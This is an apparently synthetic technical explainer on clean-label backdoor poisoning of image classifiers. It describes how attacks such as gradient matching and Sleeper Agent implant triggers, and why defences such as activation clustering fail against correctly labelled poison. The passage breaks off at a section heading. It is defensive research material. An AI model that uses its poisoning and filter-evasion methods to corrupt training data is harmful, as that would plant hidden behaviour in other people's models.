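# Activation clustering, mixup and differentially private training as defences against clean-label backdoor poisoning

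## What clean-label backdoor poisoning is and how a defence is scored

Clean-label backdoor poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker adds slightly altered examples to the training set, each with a label that a human checker would accept as correct. The trained model works normally unless its input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, which makes it return an answer the attacker has chosen. Attackers have many opportunities to add these examples because developers gather much of their training data from the web, users and outside suppliers. Inspecting the data by eye does little to reveal the altered examples because their labels are correct.

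Three defences act during training. Activation clustering sorts the training examples by the activity they produce inside a network and removes a suspicious group. Mixup blends training examples into one another. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) limits how much any single example can change the model. Most of the experiments on these defences date from before 2025 and use small image classifiers. Their results disagree widely, even for the same defence, partly because the experimenters used different attacks and scoring methods.

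### How a classifier learns

A classifier takes an input, say a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. In a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters (θ for short) turns the pixel values into a probability for each label, and the label with the highest probability is the answer. Training needs a set of labelled examples and a loss function, which gives a high number when the network does badly on an example and a low one when it does well. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. For one example it is

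loss = −log p

where p is the probability that the network assigns to the example's own label. A p of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and a p of 0.10 gives 2.3. Training is a search for parameters that make the average loss over the training set small.

The search runs on gradients. The gradient of the loss is a list with one number per parameter, and each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. A small step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes such steps on small random batches of examples:

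new θ = old θ − η × (average gradient over the batch)

with η, the learning rate, setting the size of the step. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, trained their test network for 100,000 steps on batches of 50 images, which comes to about a hundred passes through the data.

A training example influences the model only through its gradient, and the size of that gradient varies widely between examples. Under cross-entropy, the gradient on the correct label's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to that label. An image with p = 0.10 therefore has a gradient ninety times as large as one with p = 0.99, which has little further effect on the model. Images that are hard to classify influence the network most, and the first successful clean-label backdoors exploited this.

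### Backdoors, labels and targets

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) gives two conditions that a backdoor has to meet. The model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs must stay close to that of an unpoisoned model, and it must assign inputs with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class with high probability. The first condition keeps the backdoor hidden, because a developer who checks the model on ordinary test data sees nothing wrong.

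The target class is the class the attacker wants the model to predict. A source class is one whose images the attacker wants misclassified as the target class when they contain the trigger. Some attacks have a single source class, so that, for example, birds with the trigger are classified as dogs but cats with the trigger are still classified as cats. In other attacks, every class except the target is a source class, which is harder for the attacker to achieve.

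The classic backdoor attack, BadNets, introduced by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg in 2017, uses dirty labels. The attacker stamps a small patch on some images, relabels them as the target class and adds them to the training set. Nothing else in those images fits the label, so training pushes the network to rely on the patch. When Turner and colleagues reproduced the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training photographs, about 75 poisoned images were enough to implant the backdoor.

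The weakness of a dirty-label attack is that its labels are plainly wrong. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank 50,000 training images, including 100 dirty-label poisons, by loss. The 300 images with the highest loss contained about 20 of the poisons, where fewer than one would be expected by chance. A person looking through those 300 would see a picture of something else labelled "bird" and know that something was wrong.

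A clean-label attacker does not use wrong labels. Often the attacker has no choice, because they can put images on the web but the developer's own staff label them. In that case, *clean-label* describes an attack whose poisoned images would pass the staff's inspection. *HalluProbe* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in models that handle both images and text, repeats the usual view that clean-label backdoors are weaker than dirty-label ones and harder to spot. The claim that they are harder to spot has held up better than the claim that they are weaker.

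Targeted poisoning is closely related to backdoor poisoning, and researchers often try the same defences on both. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an attacker who alters a few training images so that a luggage scanner passes one particular suitcase as safe. The suitcase carries no trigger, and its image reaches the model unaltered. A backdoor attacker must also tamper with the input at test time, but can use the trigger on images that nobody had seen when the training data was poisoned. *Witches' Brew* describes its attack as in effect a backdoor that only one image activates. The two attacks are scored differently. Each trial of targeted poisoning succeeds or fails on one image, so poison success is the share of trials that succeed, whereas a single backdoor trial yields a success rate over hundreds or thousands of triggered images.

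### How correctly labelled images can teach a trigger

The simplest clean-label backdoor, which puts the trigger on images that already belong to the target class and changes nothing else, barely works. When Turner and colleagues put the trigger on a quarter of a class, more than half of the triggered test images were misclassified for only one of the ten possible target classes. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found in *Narcissus* that the plain method needs about 70% of the target class on CIFAR-10. If a picture of a dog has a patch in the corner and the label "dog", the network can easily classify it by the dog. The picture's loss drops early in training, its influence on training fades, and the network learns to rely on the patch only weakly.

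Turner and colleagues therefore altered the target-class images slightly before adding the trigger, so that a network would struggle to recognise them but a person would still agree with the label. This made the trigger the easier cue for the network to learn. With 75 such images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes, while the plain method had no effect with the same number.

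They also checked the explanation. Throughout training, the loss on the poisoned images was as low as on clean ones or lower, but the loss on the same images without the trigger stayed high. The network was classifying them by the trigger and had learned little else about them. A test that replaced the careful alterations with random noise also fits this explanation. A little noise strengthened the backdoor and a lot weakened it, presumably because a heavily noised image has no competing features left, so a network trained on such images never has to follow the trigger against strong evidence for another class.

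These poisons still display the trigger. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) describes an attack that keeps it out of the training data altogether, using feature collision. A network's later layers represent each image as a list of numbers, its features, and two images that look quite different to a person can have nearly the same features. The poisons in this attack look like ordinary target-class images, but their features are close to those of source-class images with the trigger added. A network that learns to label the poisons "dog" has to put that whole region of feature space on the dog side of the boundary, so it also labels triggered birds, whose features are in the same region, as dogs. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a counterpart for text, in which the poisoned sentences contain none of the trigger words.

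Saha and colleagues' main experiment added 100 poisoned images to 800 clean images of the target class. Accuracy on triggered source images fell from 98.7% to 43.7%, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 98.2%. Mislabelled BadNets poison achieved about the same in that set-up. The set-up favoured the attacker, because the victim took a pretrained network whose features the attacker knew, froze it and retrained only the final layer to tell two classes apart. In a variant of the experiment, accuracy on triggered images was 50% when the victim retrained one layer and 65% when the victim retrained three. A network trained from scratch starts from random weights, so the features the poison is meant to exploit do not exist yet when the attacker prepares it.

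Gradient matching aims to make correctly labelled images affect training as a mislabelled image would. Geiping and colleagues note that the attacker cannot add a mislabelled image, but that such an image would affect training only through its gradient. If the attacker can alter a group of correctly labelled images so that their gradient points the same way, then each SGD step that lowers the loss on those images also lowers the loss on the attacker's goal. The usual measure of the match is the cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It leaves out the gradients' lengths, which vary too much during training for any fixed set of images to match.

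*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea from single images to backdoors. The attacker now imitates the average gradient over many triggered source-class images, computed as if their label were the target class. As in Saha and colleagues' attack, the trigger never appears in the training set. The match can only be approximate because the attacker computes the gradients on a stand-in network, called a surrogate, and the victim's network will have different starting weights and perhaps a different design. Poisons prepared on ResNet-18, a common network design, succeeded 85% of the time when the victim also used ResNet-18, but only about 30% of the time on two other designs. Preparing them on several designs at once raised the average success rate on unfamiliar networks to between 54% and 58%.

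In all of these attacks the trigger is an arbitrary coloured patch, unrelated to the target class. Zeng and colleagues attributed the attacks' need for so much poisoned data to this, and optimised the trigger to contain features typical of the target class. An attacker can do this with examples of the target class and some loosely related images from elsewhere, without access to the rest of the training set. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder benchmark than CIFAR-10, poisoning 0.05% of the data caused 85.81% of triggered test images to be classified as the target class, compared with 1.72% for earlier clean-label attacks. Zeng and colleagues conclude that attempts to remove such a trigger will damage the model's ordinary accuracy first, because the trigger's features are about as persistent as the real ones. However, a pattern built to resemble the target class may push some images towards that class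 even in an unpoisoned model.

### The standard test, in numbers

Most of these experiments, and most tests of the defences, use CIFAR-10. Its photographs measure 32 by 32 pixels and fall into ten classes, such as airplanes and trucks, with 5,000 training images in each. The poison budget is the share or number of training images that the attacker may alter. A budget of 1% is 500 images in CIFAR-10.

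Clean-label attackers usually poison only images from the target class, in which case those 500 images are 10% of that class. Guo and colleagues use separate symbols for the poisoned share of the training set and the poisoned share of the target class, a distinction that matters when reading results. Turner and colleagues' "6%", for example, means 300 images of one class, or 0.6% of the training set. The gap between the two ratios is wider on datasets with more classes. For a defence that examines one class at a time, such as activation clustering, the relevant ratio is the larger one, the share of the class.

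The other number in the standard test is the perturbation bound, typically 16/255. A digital image stores each pixel as three brightness values, for red, green and blue, on a scale from 0 to 255. Under this bound, no value in a poisoned image may differ from the original by more than 16 steps, about 6% of the scale, but every value may change by that much at once. Mathematically, this limits the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation, which is the largest change to any single value. Geiping and colleagues treat the bound as what makes an attack clean-label, since an image changed so little still matches its label.

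It is less certain that a change of 16 steps escapes notice. Souri and colleagues cite work in which human inspectors picked out poisoned images, so they reran their attack under tighter limits. Its success rate fell from 85% at 16/255 to 56% at 10/255 and 37% at 8/255. The limit also applies only to the training images, and the trigger used at test time is a visible patch.

The budget matters as much. Souri and colleagues measured the following on ResNet-18 at 16/255, with no defence in place:

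| Poisoned images | Share of training set | Share of target class | Triggered images read as target class | Triggered images read correctly | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 1% | 24.71% | 61.04% | 92.33% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 2% | 49.76% | 40.07% | 92.34% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 5% | 72.48% | 22.77% | 92.25% |
| 400 | 0.8% | 8% | 81.44% | 15.88% | 92.12% |
| 500 | 1% | 10% | 85.27% | 12.96% | 92.16% |

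Souri and colleagues also ran the two older attacks under the same conditions (from-scratch training, 1%, 16/255). Averaged over three network designs, Saha and colleagues' hidden trigger succeeded 4.09% of the time and Turner and colleagues' attack 3.66%, against 80.47% for Sleeper Agent. The comparison is slightly unfair to Turner and colleagues' attack, which originally had no ℓ∞ bound and had to be faded to meet one.

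These budgets are large by 2026 standards. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.72% success on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned images and a bound of 10/255, and 74.41% with a single one. Its trigger is a faint checkerboard over the whole image, derived analytically without training a surrogate. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so a pattern in which every pixel differs from its neighbours is very unlike natural variation, and a network learns it quickly. Seven earlier attacks that respect the same bound, including Narcissus, reached between 0.4% and 10% at this budget. Zeng and colleagues reported much higher success for Narcissus, but an attack's strength depends on the budget, bound and dataset.

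Some of Yang and colleagues' other figures are easy to misread without both ratios. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of full-sized photographs, their budget of 0.4% of the training set is 520 images, or 40% of the target class. Still, the CIFAR-10 result makes it hard to maintain that clean-label backdoors are weak.

Attackers can also target training sets that a developer has enlarged with AI-generated images, as *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows. Existing pixel-level attacks do poorly on such images. Placing the trigger in the image generator's internal representation, before there are any pixels, raised attack success by 46.43% on average.

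### Two scores and their baselines

Two numbers measure how a backdoor attack or a defence has done:

attack success rate = triggered source-class test images that the model assigns to the target class ÷ all triggered source-class test images

clean accuracy = ordinary test images that the model labels correctly ÷ all ordinary test images

Authors differ over which images to include in the first measure. Souri and colleagues use images from one source class, while Turner and colleagues use images from every class except the target. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that covers the whole test set, including the target class. Taken literally, the formula would give a model with no backdoor a score of around 10% on CIFAR-10, because a tenth of the images belong to the target class.

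Neither score means much by itself. If a defence damages training so badly that the model guesses at random among ten classes, attack success drops to 10%, but so does clean accuracy. If the broken model instead answers "frog" to everything, its attack success rate is 100% when the attacker's target class is frogs and zero otherwise, though it has no backdoor in either case. Clean accuracy alone can't show whether a model has a backdoor. In the last column of the table above, it hardly changes as the backdoor goes from working some of the time to working almost every time, and an unpoisoned model in the same experiments scored 92.31%.

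A defended model also needs to be compared with an undefended one. Saha and colleagues' attack succeeds only 4% of the time in from-scratch training with no defence, so any defence tested against it there will seem to work well. A second comparison, with a model trained without poison, shows how much of the attack success rate is ordinary error. Yang and colleagues added their checkerboard pattern to test images, and an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 model assigned 5.20% of them to the target class. A defence that reduced their attack's success rate to 5% would therefore have removed the poison's entire effect.

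Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting how much a defence changes clean accuracy, and the loss can be large. DP-SGD cut Sleeper Agent's success to 13%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from about 92% to 70%. A result like this is hard to interpret, because a network that learns less of everything may also learn less of the trigger. Yang and colleagues' tests on six undefended network designs suggest as much. The design with the highest clean accuracy (95.53%) had the highest attack success (98.83%), and the one with the lowest clean accuracy (83.81%) had the lowest attack success (35.77%). Six designs are not many and they differ in other respects, but a fair test of a defence that greatly reduces accuracy would include an undefended model with equally low accuracy, to show whether the defence affects the backdoor in particular.

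A difference of a few points between two defences can easily be luck. Souri and colleagues picked source and target classes at random, and their attack success rate of 85.27% has a margin of 5.90 points either way. They describe individual outcomes ranging from low success to almost every triggered image being misclassified. A fall in attack success also does not mean that the model classifies triggered images correctly again. In the first row of the table, the model assigned about 14% of them to a class that was neither the source nor the target.

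An adaptive attacker knows which defence the developer uses and designs the poison to evade it. Abbasi and colleagues urge researchers to test defences against such attackers. A low attack success rate is weaker evidence that a defence works if the poison was made without any defence in mind.

### Where the three defences act

A training image sits in the dataset and then goes into a batch, the network computes a gradient from it, and the gradient changes the model's parameters. Each of the three defences acts at a different stage of this process, and all three require the defender to run the training. A company that buys a finished model from an untrusted supplier therefore can't use any of them on that model.

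Activation clustering filters the dataset. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, records the activations each image produces in the last hidden layer, and looks within each class for a group whose activations differ from the rest. The defender then removes that group and trains again in the ordinary way. The defence works only if poisoned images produce different activations from clean ones and the filter does not remove too many clean images.

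Mixup keeps the whole dataset but trains the network on weighted blends of two or more images instead of single images, with the labels blended in the same proportions. The number of images in each blend is the mixture width, k. Mixup doesn't require anyone to identify the poison, but it only helps if blending in other images weakens a faint perturbation or trigger.

DP-SGD acts on the gradients and also leaves the images unchanged. It clips each example's gradient, which means scaling it down if its length exceeds a set bound, and adds random noise before updating the parameters. Clipping is directly relevant to gradient matching, because Souri and colleagues found that images with unusually long gradients make the best poison for that attack. But the bound applies to each example separately, so 500 poisons whose gradients point in the same direction can still move a model much further than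 one can.

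## Activation clustering: how it finds and removes suspicious examples

A backdoored network can give two images the same label for different reasons, and activation clustering tries to detect that difference in the network's activations. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the defence, uses the example of stop signs that carry a sticker and the false label "speed limit". The network recognises a genuine speed-limit sign by the features of speed-limit signs, but it puts a stickered stop sign in the same class because it detects a stop sign and a sticker. The two kinds of image should therefore produce different activations.

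Earlier defences needed a large set of examples known to be clean, in one case 10,000 to 60,000 handwritten digits. Chen and colleagues wanted a method that needs only the suspect data, and believed theirs was the first.

### From the training set to two clusters

The defender first trains a network on the whole suspect dataset, so that it learns any backdoor in the data, then records the last hidden layer's activations for every training example. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues detected more poison when they used only that layer. Earlier layers respond to simple features that are little help in detecting poison, so including them probably adds noise.

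The next step is to sort the activations by class. Chen and colleagues describe sorting by label in their text, but their pseudo-code sorts by the class that the network predicts. The difference is small in practice, because a network that fits its training data well predicts the given label for nearly every example, including the poisoned ones.

A hidden layer may have a thousand units or more, and distances become less informative in so many dimensions because they become more alike. The defender therefore reduces each example's activations to a few numbers. Chen and colleagues used independent component analysis (ICA), which finds directions along which the data vary as independently as possible. They kept ten components, and six or fourteen worked about equally well. ICA gave them better results than the more common principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest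 variation.

An algorithm called k-means then splits each class in two. It places two centres among the points, assigns every point to the nearer centre and moves each centre to the average of its points. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Chen and colleagues also tried three other clustering methods, but k-means was the best for speed and accuracy.

The split that k-means looks for is the one that minimises the squared distances between the points and their own centres. For two clusters, that is the same as making this quantity as large as possible:

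s × (1 − s) × d²

where s is the share of the class in the smaller cluster and d is the distance between the two centres. The factor s × (1 − s) is 0.25 for an even split but only 0.09 for a 10/90 split. Poison that makes up 10% of a class therefore has to lie well away from the clean examples before k-means will prefer to isolate it. The distance d must be about 1.7 times what it would be for the best even split of the class. For 20 poisons in a class of 5,000, the budget of Yang and colleagues' checkerboard attack, it must be about 8 times as large. Small amounts of poison are harder to isolate, whatever their labels.

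### Three rules for judging the clusters

K-means returns two clusters for every class, poisoned or not, so the defender needs a rule to decide whether one is poison. Suppose 1,000 training images are labelled "1", but 100 of them are really zeros with a trigger in the corner. If the activations separate well, k-means returns one cluster of about 100 images and another of about 900. A clean class of 1,000 images should split more evenly, say into 480 and 520. Guo et al. (2023), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, note that k-means tends to cut a single uniform group in half.

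Chen and colleagues propose three rules. Exclusionary reclassification tests a suspect cluster by training a new model without it. The new model then classifies the removed examples, and the defender calculates

score = l ÷ p

where l is the number of removed examples that the new model assigns to their given label, and p is the number that it assigns to the most common other class. A score above a threshold T means that the cluster is legitimate, and a score below T means that it is poison. The default for T is 1.

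In the example, the new model was trained without any images containing the trigger, so it might classify 94 of the 100 removed images as zeros and 2 as ones. The score is 2 ÷ 94, or about 0.02. The defender concludes that the cluster is poison and that its source class is zero. If the defender instead removes 480 genuine images of ones from a clean class, a model trained on the other 520 should classify most of them correctly, and the score will be far above 1.

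The relative size rule needs no extra training. The defender sets a limit on the share of a class that an attacker could have poisoned, and flags any cluster whose share is smaller. With a limit of 15%, the rule flags the 100 false examples and nothing in the clean class. (The 2018 text flags only clusters below the limit, while Chen and colleagues' published workshop version also flags those exactly at it.) The limit must be higher than the true share of poison but lower than the smaller cluster's share in any clean class. In their survey, Guo and colleagues give 30% as the highest limit and note that the poison must be a minority of its class.

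The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each point it is

silhouette = (b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b)

where a is the point's average distance to the other points in its own cluster and b is its average distance to the points in the other cluster. A value near 1 means that the point is much closer to its own cluster, and a value near 0 means that it lies on the border. The defender averages these values over the class. A high average suggests two real groups, and the defender treats the smaller one as poison. Chen and colleagues recommend finding out what is normal from trusted clean data. Without such data, they suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

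The defender can also look at a flagged cluster before removing it. For images, Chen and colleagues made a mosaic of thumbnails, which makes it easy to recognise stop signs with stickers as poison in the speed-limit class. For text, they listed each cluster's typical words.

Once the defender has identified the poison, the simplest repair is to delete it and retrain from scratch. A faster option is to give the poison its correct label and continue training the existing network on it. On an MNIST set with 33% poison, this took 14 passes through the relabelled examples, compared with 80 passes through the full dataset for retraining. Each class's test error on a mixture of clean and triggered digits fell from 31–35% to at most 1.6%.

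### The original experiments

Every poisoned example in Chen and colleagues' experiments had a false label. On MNIST, they inverted a few pixels in the bottom right corner of some digits and labelled each as the next digit up, with nines becoming zeros. These examples made up 10%, 15% or 33% of a class. On LISA, a dataset of traffic signs cropped from video taken from a moving car, they pasted a picture of a sticky note onto stop signs and labelled them as speed limit signs, at rates of 15% and 33%. The network did not learn this backdoor at rates of 10% or less. They also added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and labelled them negative. These reviews made up 10% of the negative class.

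On MNIST with 10% poison, activation clustering correctly sorted 99.97% of examples into poisoned and clean. Calling every example clean would already be 90% accurate, so the F1 score is more informative. It combines the share of flagged examples that are poisoned with the share of poisoned examples that are flagged, and it was 99.96%. Results were nearly identical at the other poison rates on MNIST, and accuracy and F1 were both 100% on LISA and the film reviews.

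Clustering the raw MNIST pixels instead of the activations gave an accuracy of 58.6% and an F1 score of 15.8% at the 10% rate. The separation therefore depends on what the network has learned, not only on how the images look.

Chen and colleagues also worried that k-means might split a varied class along its natural divisions and miss the poison. They merged the sevens, eights and nines into one class and poisoned it with fours, fives and sixes. They also poisoned the warning signs, a class that includes everything from pedestrian crossings to road dips, with stop signs and speed limits. Detection accuracy was at least 99.9% in each case. Their explanation is that the network had to learn to distinguish the merged sevens and eights from fours, but not from each other. A mislabelled four still produces activations close to those of other fours.

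The three rules were compared on ten classes, with and without poison. The poison rate was 15% for digits and speed limits, 30% for warning signs and 10% for reviews.

| Class | Smaller cluster, poisoned | Smaller cluster, clean | Reclassification score, poisoned | Reclassification score, clean | Silhouette, poisoned | Silhouette, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 15% | 47% | 0.01 | 15.18 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
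| Digit 1 | 15% | 42% | 0 | 8.92 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Digit 2 | 15% | 43% | 0.01 | 8.35 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Digit 3 | 15% | 44% | 0.01 | 6.49 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Digit 4 | 15% | 30% | 0 | 15.47 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Digit 5 | 15% | 37% | 0 | 9.4 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Digits 7 to 9 | 15% | 30% | 0.01 | 23.74 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Speed limits | 15% | 37% | 0.13 | 3.54 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Warning signs | 29% | 45% | 0 | 5.83 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
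| Negative reviews | 9% | 44% | 0.01 | 315.5 | 0.30 | 0.07 |

Exclusionary reclassification worked best, as Chen and colleagues conclude. No poisoned cluster scored above 0.13 and no clean one below 3.54, so the default threshold of 1 separated them by a wide margin. The silhouette rule made mistakes at both ends of its suggested range of 0.10 to 0.15. If scores equal to the threshold count as suspicious, 0.10 flags three clean classes and misses one poisoned class, while 0.15 flags no clean classes but misses three poisoned ones. Chen and colleagues write that poison consistently raised a class's silhouette score, but the warning signs class scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

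These were favourable conditions, with simple data, conspicuous triggers and a lot of poison in each target class. Activation clustering did worse in later tests on CIFAR-10. *Poison as a Cure* (2019) found that when the trigger was an overlay on the image, the method detected less than half of the poison for four of nine pairs of classes. Guo and colleagues cite work in which k-means failed to separate poisoned examples from clean ones when the trigger was a single pixel.

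*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) tested activation clustering at poison rates kept as low as each attack allowed. Activation clustering found all of the BadNets poison in all three runs. For Blend, another dirty-label attack but with a fainter trigger, it found an average of 65.6% of the poison, with a standard deviation of 46.4 points. Those figures are consistent with two runs that found nearly all the poison and one that found none, so a single run can be misleading.

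Chen and colleagues' explanation also relied largely on the false labels, because the mislabelled examples kept the activations of their source class. A correctly labelled poisoned example shows a genuine member of the target class, and activation clustering often fails to separate it from the clean examples.

### Where the loss of accuracy comes from

The defence takes extra computing time because the defender has to train one network to obtain the activations and normally another on the filtered data. Exclusionary reclassification can require further runs. The larger risk is losing clean examples. Some filters, such as spectral signatures, remove a share of the data that the defender fixes in advance, but Souri and colleagues point out that activation clustering does not. The amount it removes depends on where k-means divides a class.

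A defender who wrongly flags a clean class therefore loses a large share of its examples. In the table above, the smaller cluster of a clean class held between 30% and 47% of the class. According to *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), a paper on backdoors in malware detectors, Chen and colleagues' code treats any cluster below 35% as poison. That threshold would have flagged two of the ten clean classes and removed 30% of each.

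Other settings remove even more. Chen and colleagues released their method through IBM's open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) lists rules based on the clusters' size, the distance between them and how tightly packed they are. The current documentation for the toolbox's *art.defences.detector.poison* module describes an option named "smaller", which marks the cluster with fewer examples as poison even when the clusters are almost equal in size. Applied to the ten clean classes in the table, this option would discard about 40% of the examples on average. The module can recheck flagged clusters by exclusionary reclassification, but the threshold for this is unset by default. Removing so many examples may explain why Souri and colleagues measured 72% clean accuracy with activation clustering, down from about 92% without a defence.

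One safeguard is to apply the size rule only where two clusters fit the data well. A second implementation, ain-soph's *training filtering*, offers this as an option and uses the silhouette score to check the fit. But the score does not reliably show which classes are clean. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the right threshold varies with the kind of data. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), many sets of purely clean images had higher silhouette scores than sets that included images with triggers. Those backdoors came from ordinary training without poison, so the result is better evidence of how variable clean data are than of how often the defence misses an attack. *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025) reports that, in network traffic, three clusters fitted the "benign" class better than two, and activation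 clustering failed to detect the backdoor.

The filter can also remove the clean examples from a poisoned class and keep poisoned ones. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022) reports a test in which activation clustering flagged every clean example in the target class but missed 56.64% of the poisoned ones. After filtering, the class contained only poisoned examples, and a model trained on the filtered data still learned the backdoor.

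*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* reports results for activation clustering on data with no poison, which show how much the defence itself reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 3.5% of the images, and clean accuracy after retraining fell from 94.1% to 91.6%. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, it flagged 7.1%, and accuracy fell from 97.0% to 95.3%.

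The drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 is large for so few removed images. STRIP, another detector in the same comparison, flagged 10.3% of the clean CIFAR-10 data but reduced accuracy by only 1.3 points. Activation clustering probably has a larger effect because it removes images in groups. On CIFAR-10, 3.5% is about 1,750 images, which would be about a third of a class if they all came from the same one. The network also represents the images in a cluster similarly, so retraining may leave out most examples of a particular kind of bird or truck.

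## Why correctly labelled poison is hard to separate by clustering

Activation clustering works only if three assumptions hold. The poisoned images must produce different activations from the clean images of their class. That difference must be larger than the other differences within the class, because k-means splits the class into only two clusters. The defender's rule for judging the clusters must also distinguish poison from an unusual group of clean images. All three assumptions are less likely to hold in a clean-label attack, because the poisoned images are correctly labelled.

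### Whether the poison produces different activations

A stop sign with a trigger, labelled "speed limit", differs from the rest of its class in both its content and its trigger. A correctly labelled poison image differs only in the attacker's changes, and how much those affect the activations depends on the attack. Pictures of dogs with only a patch added should produce activations close to those of other dogs. Turner and colleagues' poisons should be easier to separate, because the network classifies them mainly by the trigger. In the hidden-trigger attack and Sleeper Agent, the training images contain no trigger, so the defender cannot find a group of images that share one.

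Recent authors disagree about how far this assumption holds. *Backdoor Defense via Enhanced Splitting and Trap Isolation* (2025) notes that most defences treat backdoor examples as outside the distribution of clean data, and argues that they can also lie inside it, where they are hard to spot as outliers. In *CSC*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that poisoned examples form isolated clusters early in training, because the network learns the trigger faster than ordinary features. Each could be right about different attacks. The two clean-label attacks that Shi and colleagues tested put the trigger on the training images, which gives the network something to learn quickly.

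An attacker can also try to make the activations of triggered and clean images similar. In *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran k-means on both sets of activations and scored the result with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when the clusters match the true division and about 0 when they match it no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, BadNets scored 0.74 and WaNet, an attack that warps the image slightly, scored 0.99. Zhang and colleagues' own attack, which moves each triggered image's activations close to those of the target class, scored 0.48. None of these is a clean-label poisoning attack. BadNets changes the labels, WaNet's attacker controls the training, and Zhang and colleagues edit the last layer of a finished model. Their result is a reason to doubt the general assumption that poisoned and clean activations form separate clusters,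 but it doesn't measure how often that assumption fails for clean-label poison.

### Whether k-means cuts along that difference

Even if the poison produces different activations, k-means may split the class along some other difference. It will isolate a small group of poisoned images only if they lie far from the clean ones. Mislabelled poison is separated from the clean images by roughly the distance between two classes, which the network has learned to tell apart. With correct labels, the distance comes only from the trigger or perturbation, and it may be smaller than the natural variation within the class, such as the difference between airplanes in the sky and airplanes on a runway. Guo et al. observe that this variation does split clean classes into several clusters.

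Clean-label attackers have usually needed to poison more of the target class than dirty-label attackers, which helps the defender because a larger share is easier to isolate. By the k-means formula, poison that makes up 40% of a class can be isolated with about 60% of the separation needed at 10%. This advantage shrinks as attackers learn to succeed with fewer poisoned images.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Wicked Oddities*, tested activation clustering on clean-label poison. The attacker in their threat model supplies the images for one class and knows nothing about the other classes or the victim's network. They poisoned 10% of one CIFAR-10 class and trained a ResNet-18 on the result. They used three triggers: a small checkerboard patch, a faint Hello Kitty picture blended into the image, and SIG, a pattern of sinusoidal stripes. For each trigger, they chose the images to poison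 in three ways: at random, by using a pretrained network to pick images that were hard to classify, and by doing the same with a network trained on the target class together with unrelated images.

Activation clustering removed none of the poison in any of the nine combinations. In six it removed nothing, and in the other three it removed about 3% of the clean images. With no defence, attacks of this kind made the model classify between 38% and 92% of triggered images as the target class, depending on the trigger and how the attacker chose which images to poison. A cluster containing only the poison would have been about a tenth of its class, small enough for a 15% size limit to flag. The most likely explanation is that k-means never isolated the poison. This is more surprising for the hard images than for the random ones, because the attacker chose the hard images for being unlike the rest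 of their class.

Spectral signatures and SPECTRE, which look for outliers along the directions in which a network's internal representations vary most, did little better in the same experiment. They removed between 28% and 77% of the poison, but also about half of the clean images. Deleting half of the training set at random would remove about 50% of the poison, and the filters removed less than that in ten of the eighteen tests.

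Shi and colleagues also tested activation clustering on ten attacks against CIFAR-10. The table shows results for the two clean-label attacks and, for comparison, two dirty-label ones.

| Attack | Labels | Share of the poison that the filter removed | Share of the removed images that were poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | Clean | 57.4% | 5.4% |
| Label-consistent (Turner and colleagues) | Clean | 14.3% | 1.2% |
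| BadNets | Dirty | 80.9% | 37.2% |
| Blended Hello Kitty | Dirty | 100% | 23.7% |

Activation clustering removed about 82 clean images for every label-consistent poison, so poison made up about 1.2% of the images it removed. If images were removed at random, the share of poison among them should match the share in the whole training set. Activation clustering therefore did better than chance against this attack only if poison made up less than 1.2% of the training set.

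Shi and colleagues' filter found 57.4% of the SIG poison, while Nguyen and colleagues' found none. Part of the gap probably arises because Shi and colleagues' version flags clusters more readily, and a filter that discards more images will find more poison even by chance. Shi and colleagues' version removed more than ten images for every poisoned image in the dataset, while Nguyen and colleagues' removed nothing in any of the SIG tests.

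### Why reclassification tends to clear clean-label poison

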